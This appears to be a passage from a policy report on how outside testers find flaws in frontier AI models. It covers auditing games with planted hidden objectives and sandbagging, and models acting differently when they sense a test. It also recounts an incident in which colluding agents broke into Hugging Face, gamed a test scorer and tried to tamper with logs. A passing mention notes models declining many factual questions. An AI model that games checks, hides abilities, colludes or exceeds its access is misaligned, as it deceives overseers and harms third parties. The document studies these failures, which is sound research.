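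### Auditing games

Nobody knows how many flaws testers miss in a real model. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal it. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Anyone who relied on one of these teams, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the objective. One model and four teams are too few to estimate how strongly the teams' misses were correlated.

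Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered users, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

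The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9% when it also had Petri, an automated auditing program that stages many conversations with a model and summarises them. But each set-up had different strengths. In 64 runs each, the agent with Petri identified a tendency to defer to users who are wrong 41 times, against 17 for chat alone. It identified a hidden concern with animal welfare 37 times, against 60 for chat alone. A firm or state that picked its one tester by overall score would choose chat alone and usually miss the deference.

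The Petri runs also suggest a reason to prefer separate testers to one tester with every tool. The agent that used Petri could still chat with the model, but it chatted only about a third as often in runs where it read the summaries, and in half of those runs it used the chats to test ideas from Petri. Two testers working separately wouldn't crowd out each other's ideas like this. But human auditors may be better than a small AI model at dividing their attention.

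Changing tools barely helped on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against confession. The agent's average success rate on these models across the tools was only 22.2%. Nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best beat it by just 2.1 percentage points. The same agent used all these tools, so a more capable investigator might have used them better.

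Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow training leaves recognisable traces in the model.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game for human testers. A model sandbags when it hides its true abilities during a test. The researchers, from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the testers. Earlier games, including the one by Marks and colleagues, had no such decoys.

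The testing team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three sound models of sandbagging. It then had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out the full abilities of both sandbagging models, and the team caught the one it had missed. But training also improved some of the sound models, and the team's final score was two out of five, still worse than chance.

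A second team using the first phase's methods might well have fallen for the same decoys. Permission to train the models, which corresponds to the tuning access in Charnock and colleagues' AL2, probably helped more than extra hours of reading transcripts would have. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including those in a practice game, and one testing team are too few to estimate detection rates. The testers' opponents had also deliberately trained the models to deceive them, as a malicious developer might, so flaws that arise by accident could be easier to find.

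### Evaluation awareness as a shared blind spot

Suppose that a model misbehaves only in real use and can recognise every black-box test. The chance m that one black-box tester misses the flaw is then 1, and so is the chance m^k that all k testers miss it. Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would all miss it too if they ran recognisable tests through the same interface. They might find it if they used the model for their own work, because it could then misbehave in front of them.

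Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages from o3's written reasoning in which it speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box tester would still have seen o3 misbehave, but would have underestimated how often.

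A model's awareness that it is being tested can also cast doubt on a perfect score. Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform if it understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead the company to remove some of its abilities. The model scored 100% on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in cases without the incentive to underperform. A tester who saw only the answers would have missed these signs. OpenAI itself reports this result and says that, since GPT-5, it has given Apollo and METR reasoning records where they need them.

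A model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. A tester who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns related to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

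Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It wants evaluators to have the model's full written reasoning, permission to tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's internal activity. Apollo argues that if a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo earns its income from this kind of testing and would benefit from the access, but its reasoning is sound because none of the experiments on o3 or Mythos Preview was possible through an ordinary customer's account.

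White-box access does not guarantee detection, however. In AuditBench, white-box tools raised the agent's success on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. The best tools overall were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and the most successful reached 58.0%. With one of them, the agent found in 29 of 32 runs that certain models gave Anthropic's researchers only praise, which no white-box tool helped to uncover. These black-box tools needed more control over the model's input than a chat window gives. In the sandbagging game, reading internal activity correctly pointed to one of the dishonest models, but the planted double negatives caused false alarms.

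None of AuditBench's behaviours depended on the model recognising a test, so its results do little to weaken Apollo's main argument. They are, however, evidence against replacing black-box testers with white-box ones. It is better to have both, but outsiders can do white-box testing only if whoever holds the model grants access or has published the weights.

### The cost of false alarms

More testers also raise more false alarms. If each of five testers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound model, the probability that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 20 testers, the probability is 64%. A false alarm can delay a useful model and take up investigators' time.

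Using several testers also makes each alarm less informative. Suppose again that one model in five has a flaw, and that half of these flaws are easy to find and half are hard. If a lone tester raises an alarm, the probability that the model is flawed is 69%. If people know only that at least one of five similar testers raised an alarm, it is 44%.

An obvious remedy is to act only when several testers agree. Continuing the same example, the table shows what different rules would achieve.

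| When the alarm counts | All flaws detected | Hard flaws detected | Sound models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone tester raises it | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of five raises it | 70% | 41% | 23% |
| At least two of five raise it | 54% | 8% | 2% |
| At least three of five raise it | 48% | 1% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the five testers to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it finds fewer of the hard flaws than a single tester would. Extra testers are most useful for finding these flaws, because often only one of the five will notice anything.

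One tester's alarm is usually a good reason to look again. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis about a model's behaviour is much easier than thinking of the right one. Their agent sometimes had the relevant evidence and still didn't guess the behaviour. Once one tester has described a suspected flaw, others can look for it specifically, and they should be far more likely to find it than when they were searching for any flaw at all. They need a description detailed enough to follow and access to the same version of the model.

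## What outsiders and rival developers have found in practice

Auditing games measure how well testers find flaws that somebody planted. The evidence on flaws that arise on their own is a short list of public cases. The important questions in each case are who found the problem, what access they had, whether the developer already knew, and whether anyone could have found it if one firm or state had controlled every frontier model.

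### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each firm also reported how its own models did. Both used the public API, but each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other's tests could run.

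Anthropic's most laborious test used an AI agent, a version of Opus 4 without refusal training, to play users and invent situations. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Opus 4 scored them, usually without being told which model was being tested. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack or writing spyware, when their standing instructions encouraged it. In most cases, a simple request from the simulated user was enough. On most tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to eventually endorse apparent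 delusions. Anthropic found no model from either company that was "egregiously misaligned".

OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were the best of those tested at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals. Without web access, they declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that tempt a model to misbehave and then lie about it. Over 100 runs of each scenario, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of this behavior, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost the same overall.

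Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew. OpenAI had found similar results for its reasoning models internally, and it said the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic's tests on whistleblowing and "spiritual" conversations covered areas that OpenAI had not prioritised. Outsiders gained more than OpenAI did, because they no longer had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how its models behaved.

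Both firms warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could read and quote Opus 4's. OpenAI noticed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it was deceiving. OpenAI had developed almost all its deception scenarios using its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude.

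Even Anthropic's own methods gave different results for o3. The first agent found o3 roughly as cautious about misuse as Sonnet 4 and more cautious than Opus 4. A second agent, which Anthropic ran 50 times on each model without a list of scenarios, did not find o3 more cautious than the Claude 4 models.

A rival has a commercial reason to find faults, but in a mutual test it also has a reason to be lenient. Both companies published results that favoured the competitor, so rivalry alone can't explain what they found. They also exchanged results before publication, which is a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings, but readers can't tell whether either side softened its findings.

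If a single firm or state had controlled frontier AI, there would have been no rival to run these tests. A non-profit with the same access could have done much of the same work, and Anthropic was already releasing some of its test materials for others to use. But the rival contributed tools and staff that few non-profits have. Bowman and colleagues say that a significant fraction of alignment testing work happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. If only one company did that work, nobody else would have comparable in-house methods for testing its models. Bowman and colleagues nonetheless expect joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because these exercises take a lot of organising.

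### An American agency tests Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has evaluated a series of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

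CAISI, the evaluator, had an interest in this result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An agency under those orders has more reason to look hard for faults in Chinese models than in American ones.

CAISI's later work is easier to trust because it describes the method in more detail and includes some findings that favour DeepSeek. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.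 The table compares V4 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it matched by DeepSeek's figures.

| Benchmark | Questions held out from the public | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 46% |
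| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% |

V4 keeps up on the science and mathematics tests but falls well behind on both held-out tests. It also falls behind on the hacking test, so familiarity with public questions is probably not the whole explanation. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, and it is not known whether it left out worse ones.

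CAISI also found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In another report, CAISI described the safeguards and security of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as mixed, but potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than those of other Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can download these models and rerun the public tests, but not PortBench, which CAISI has kept private.

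Published weights let CAISI run V4 on rented hardware with settings it controlled. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was harder to test because its weights were not out yet. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, reports that the way K3 was hosted limited the two institutes to a selection of cyber tests. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They did establish that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests.

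These evaluations cover abilities, safeguards and, in the 2025 report, political slant, but not whether a model pursues aims of its own. They show that a rival government will pay for tests and publish unflattering results without the developer's approval. If one state owned all frontier models, a foreign government could still want to test them, but it would be unable to unless that state sold access or published weights.

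### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model the system used. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one.

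Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a capable model outside the leading firms' control, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. If one company had controlled every capable model, Hugging Face would have had to ask that company to lift its safeguards or do the work more slowly.

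OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and announced this publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally, with their usual refusals reduced.

Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's statement refers to that announcement. It is less clear which company discovered the attack first. OpenAI says that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, but it doesn't say when, and it says that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two companies' teams made contact. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have gone public without Hugging Face's announcement.

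More information came out under pressure. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to share far more so that others could learn from the case. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to sell. It had also found that its models had used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a 23-page account at about the same time. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August.

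Customers and most outside evaluators could not have found this problem by testing OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the internal research model was the main driver. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, and OpenAI's July statement cites a UK AISI evaluation that found such models increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations. That evaluation was a warning about the models' capabilities, but it did not show that they would attack a company without being asked to.

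Hugging Face did not need access to OpenAI's models to notice a break-in, so a victim could do the same if frontier AI had only one holder. Identifying the culprit might even be easier, because there would be fewer suspects. But proof would still depend on the holder's records, and a victim who wanted to examine the model would have to ask the suspect for access.

### What METR and Redwood Research concluded

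OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

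OpenAI first said, in July, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test they were taking, but METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scorer accept their cheating, and they tried to tamper with logs.

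The difference matters to anyone who relies on test scores. Stolen answers spoil one test, and the tester can replace the questions. Agents that cooperate for days to deceive a scorer could deceive it again with new questions, and perhaps deceive other scorers too. OpenAI's staff had the same records and may have reached this view themselves, but it was more credible coming from outsiders.

The investigation was also limited. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI at first gave them only two and then invited them back twice. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had too much material to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report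 describes as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI also decided which dates counted as part of the incident, and it could redact the report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

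Without the model, the investigators could read what the agents did and wrote, but they couldn't rerun the situation with one thing changed to find out whether the agents attacked because of the impossible-looking test, the message board or something in their training. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigators in such cases to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search training records to see how often similar things happened before.

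This investigation needed the consent of one company and no rival, so it could have taken place under a monopoly. The same is true of an earlier case that went better. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is the clearest example here of an outsider finding something the developer had missed. It is also good evidence that a lone holder could be tested well if it wanted to be.

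But Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers and reputation when they agreed to these visits, and OpenAI was also answering for an attack that its victim had already made public. The visits can't show how willing a firm or state that controlled frontier AI would be to allow similar visits without those pressures.

### How one disclosure led to another

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that Anthropic reviewed its own records in light of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies during tests months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware at another. Freedman and Hadfield say that nobody detected these incidents when they happened. They also mention a more recent incident at Meta but don't describe it or say what led to its disclosure.

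Freedman and Hadfield, who argue for licensed outside verifiers, write that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to tell. This is too strong for the attack on Hugging Face, since Hugging Face published first. It is closer to the truth for Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept its findings to itself, perhaps only the three companies could have uncovered them, and only by noticing an intrusion that was by then months old and working out who was behind it.

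The sequence suggests that having several developers helps even when none of them tests another's models. Anthropic had evidence of its own failures on file for months but didn't look for it until a competitor reported something similar. A firm or state that alone controlled frontier AI would have no competitor to learn from in this way. It could still learn from its own accidents, as OpenAI did when its review found the other accounts its models had entered. But if all its accidents went unnoticed, nothing would prompt it to investigate unless a victim came forward.

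One example is limited evidence, and other things might have led Anthropic to check, such as a routine audit or a complaint from one of the three companies. Still, the case shows that a leading developer's ordinary monitoring can miss its own models breaking into other firms.

### Whether a weaker model can stand in for the leading one

Outsiders who can't access the leading model may be able to test a weaker one, most likely an open-weight model. How useful that is depends on what they want to know.

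Testing a weaker model gives a rough minimum for the dangerous abilities of stronger ones. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all of it in one of ten attempts. A tester with access only to K3 could reasonably have guessed that better models would succeed more often, and the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

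But the minimum can be far too low. In another test, the institutes counted how often models achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 failed to achieve it in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. K3's score gave no basis for predicting that result, because a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding.

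Bad behaviour is harder to extrapolate from one model to another than ability, because it need not increase or decrease as models improve. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, o3 was much more careful about misuse than GPT-4o, so a tester with access only to GPT-4o would have expected o3 to be worse than it was. Similarly, a tester with only the DeepSeek models in CAISI's first report would have greatly overestimated how easily American models could be hijacked. The attack on Hugging Face is a reason not to assume that testers will always err by overestimating the risk.

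Two models can also get similar scores but have different weaknesses, so testing only one can miss the other's. OpenAI told models to act as mathematics tutors who must not give away answers, then had simulated students try to get the answers. The two best performers, o3 and Sonnet 4, both resisted most attempts. But o3 was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a request on behalf of a blind student. Sonnet 4 resisted those appeals but was more likely to believe a claim that the rules had changed during the conversation.

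Open-weight models are still good for developing methods, as Sheshadri and colleagues did in their auditing games, because testers can retrain them without anyone's permission. A method that finds planted flaws in an open model may also work on the leading model, even if the flaws are different, but testers would need access to the leading model to find out.

Weights alone may not be enough, either. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them to estimate the worst a malicious user could make them do. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says this work required infrastructure and expertise not commonly found outside major AI developers. It therefore asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, and their comments led to changes in the final process. But if OpenAI is right about the resources required,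 outsiders might struggle to run the most demanding tests even on a model they can download.

Researchers who wanted to know whether other models would cooperate against a scorer, as OpenAI's agents did, could run many copies of an open-weight model on a similar test. If the copies colluded, that would suggest a cause common to how companies train such models, and every developer would have reason to check. If they didn't, the researchers would have learned little about OpenAI's prototype, because the open model might have been less capable or trained differently.

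### What the public record leaves out

We know about these cases because somebody noticed the flaws and somebody published them. Other flaws go unnoticed or unpublished, which distorts the picture in more than one direction.

A firm that fixes flaws without publishing them can make outside testers look more important than they are. Suppose a developer's staff find 60 serious flaws in its models and publish four, while outsiders find another ten and publish eight. The public would see 12 flaws, two-thirds of them found by outsiders, although outsiders found only one in seven of all the flaws discovered. The opposite can happen if the outsiders' findings are the ones kept secret.

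OpenAI said in November 2025 that it reviews and approves what its outside testers publish, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. The contract terms it released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with whatever testers produce by using them. OpenAI says it tries to make publication possible, and METR and Apollo Research have both published reports after such a review. But a tester who found something alarming in a model that was never released would generally need OpenAI's written permission to publish the finding.

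Short testing periods and usage limits also leave gaps in the record of outside testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, says both exist because testers depend on access that companies grant voluntarily.

The largest gap is probably misbehaviour that stays inside the developer. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was the company attacked. If a model instead sabotaged its own developer's safety research, or quietly spoiled the training of its successor, no other company would have a break-in to report. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has said that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. Only the developer's own staff could notice, unless it had given outsiders access beforehand.

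## Why a dominant holder may withhold, avoid or shape alarming results

Some of the gaps in the public record may be deliberate. An alarming result can reduce a developer's sales, delay its work or weaken its authority if others learn of it, and the developer usually has the most say over whether they do. To prevent this, a firm or state can keep the result secret, avoid running the test, or let outsiders run it while choosing who they are and what they may publish. Economists have studied all three strategies in other industries. Their models suggest that a holder without close rivals would often gain less from hiding bad news, but would also find it easier to hide.

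### What outsiders can infer from silence

In a classic and reassuring result, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller who can prove how good a product is gains nothing by keeping quiet about it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

Suppose that a safety test grades models from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), that every grade is equally common, and that outsiders at first assume a developer that publishes no grade has a 3, the average. Developers with a 4 or a 5 will publish, because doing so makes them look better than average. The silent developers now have grades of 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so those with a 3 publish too. The average falls to 1.5, and those with a 2 publish. Only developers with a 1 stay silent, so outsiders can infer their grade. Economists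 call this process unravelling.

Outsiders can infer bad news from a developer's silence only if they know it has a result. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye showed that a seller can keep bad news hidden when buyers aren't sure it has any news. A developer that hides a terrible result then looks the same to outsiders as one that never ran the test.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious problem, and that a perfect test would reveal it. The developer publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Let q be the probability outsiders assign to the developer having run the test. If the model has the problem, the developer is always silent. If the model is sound, the developer is silent only if it didn't run the test, which has probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule, silence raises the probability of a problem to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − q)).

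| Outsiders' estimate that the developer ran the test | Probability of a problem, given silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% |

Outsiders can infer a bad result from a developer's silence only if they are nearly certain that the test took place. They seldom are with AI models, because a developer runs many tests and can publish a long report on the ones its model passed. Readers may not notice that other results are missing.

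The classic argument also assumes that a seller can prove its good news. When a developer announces a good score on a private test, outsiders have to trust the developer unless they can rerun the test.

### What outsiders lose without rivals' results

Rivals' published results affect how outsiders interpret a developer's silence. Suppose three firms have comparable models, and two of them publish the results of a test for sabotage. Outsiders learn that the test exists, that a firm can run it before release, and roughly what a normal result looks like. If this raises their estimate that the third firm also ran the test from 50% to 90%, the chance of a problem given its silence rises from 33% to 71%. A government that would intervene at a 50% chance of a problem would now act. A lone holder could say that the test wasn't ready or didn't suit its model, and few outsiders would know enough to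 contradict it.

Outsiders also need rivals' results to judge a developer's explanation of bad news. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its agents' attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" for the world and evidence of what highly capable agents can now do without proper safeguards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI's internal culture instead. Both have a stake in their explanations, since OpenAI would rather the whole industry shared the problem and Bonta is suing OpenAI. But outsiders can compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which found that its own models had broken into three companies. That supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, though it doesn't rule out carelessness at both firms. If OpenAI had been the only frontier developer, outsiders would have had much less evidence to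 distinguish a weakness in the technology from a weakness in the company.

A promise to report bad news creates a different risk, because outsiders may then treat silence as evidence of safety. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of rogue behaviour. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, OpenAI said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Suppose the chance of a serious incident in any quarter is 20%, and outsiders expect the company to detect and report 70% of such incidents. A quarter without a report then lowers their estimate of the chance that one occurred from 20% to about 7%. A company that concealed every incident would get the same benefit, because outsiders could not distinguish its silence from an honest company's.

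The record so far gives outsiders reason to be less trusting. CNA reports that AI firms have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

### When withholding pays

A holder gains on average by withholding a result if the benefit is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss. The benefit might be several months of sales, or freedom from a restriction the government would otherwise impose. The loss includes the penalty for the problem and any penalty for hiding it.

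Suppose a holder gains half as much from withholding an alarming result as it would lose if an outside tester found the problem, and each tester independently has a 20% chance of finding it. With three testers, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%, so the holder still gains slightly on average by withholding. With a fourth, the chance rises to 59%, and the holder loses on average. One more tester can therefore change a holder's behaviour even if that tester never finds anything.

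But the holder knows which problem it is hiding. If each tester has only a 5% chance of finding that problem, it takes 14 testers to deter withholding. If the testers shared blind spots, it would take more. The threat of exposure is therefore weakest for the problems that outsiders are least likely to find.

Victims, courts and employees can also expose a problem. Employees would be especially important if a single holder controlled frontier AI, because they don't have to ask for access to the model. How likely they are to tell an outsider depends on how safe they feel. If 30 employees know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of telling an outside evaluator, there is a 79% chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 1%, the chance that at least one will falls to 26%.

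These calculations treat the holder as one person who weighs advantages and disadvantages. In a large organisation, the manager who hides a result may collect a bonus and leave before anyone finds out, and the chief executive may never know. A firm can therefore hide a problem even when doing so is bad for the firm.

### When a developer would rather not know

A developer can avoid having alarming results to hide by not running tests. Economists have found that a duty to disclose can encourage this. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Steven Shavell (1994) examined how disclosure rules affect a seller's incentive to investigate what it is selling. A seller that must reveal whatever it learns gains less by investigating, because it can no longer use the good news and hide the bad.

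Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a law requiring sellers to publish any test results they have can lead to fewer tests, unless it also specifies which tests to run. If sellers may keep results secret, buyers don't believe a seller that claims not to have tested, because it could be hiding a bad result. The seller therefore tests and publishes. If sellers must publish every result, buyers can believe a seller that says it hasn't tested. They then treat its product as average, which the seller may prefer to the risk of a bad result.

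Whether the holder is better off not knowing about a flaw depends on who bears the harm and whether the holder can fix the flaw. Suppose a release is worth 100 to the holder, and there is again a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the holder releases a flawed model, it loses 60 and other people lose 500. If a test reveals the flaw, the holder must publish the result, and the government blocks the release.

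| Situation | Value to the holder without a test | Value to the holder with a test |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw can't be fixed, and the holder pays 60 for the harm | 88 | 80 |
| The flaw can't be fixed, and the law makes the holder pay 150 | 70 | 80 |
| The holder can fix the flaw for 20 and then release, and otherwise pays 60 | 88 | 96 |

In the first row, the holder prefers not to test, even though an untested release would cause other people an average of 100 in harm, more than the release is worth to the holder. Greater liability or a cheap repair makes testing worthwhile. The holder is therefore most tempted to remain ignorant of a flaw when it is expensive to fix and mostly harms other people. Some forms of misalignment could meet both conditions, for example if the only reliable remedy were retraining the model.

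Knowing about a danger can also increase a developer's legal risk. California alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A developer that never looked for a danger might more easily deny such a charge, although a court could treat its failure to look as negligence.

A developer that deliberately avoids testing is hard to catch, because there is no result to leak. Outsiders may notice only a change in the organisation. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, says that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may run the same tests or better ones, but outsiders can't tell from the reorganisation alone, so they are less certain about what OpenAI has tested.

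Rivals can partly correct each other's omissions because they don't all neglect the same questions. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it examined some behaviours that OpenAI had not made a priority. A lone holder's decision not to investigate something might go uncorrected for as long as outsiders lacked access to the model.

### Choosing the testers

A holder can also let in outside testers and try to influence what they find. The main concern in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) is assessors who depend on the company they assess. An assessor may rely on one company for most of its income. Its staff may own shares in an AI company they used to work for, or hope to get a job at the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions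 in consulting fees from it. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence than a single scandal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected a group of factories and, for two years, assigned their auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, and later rewarded auditors for accuracy.

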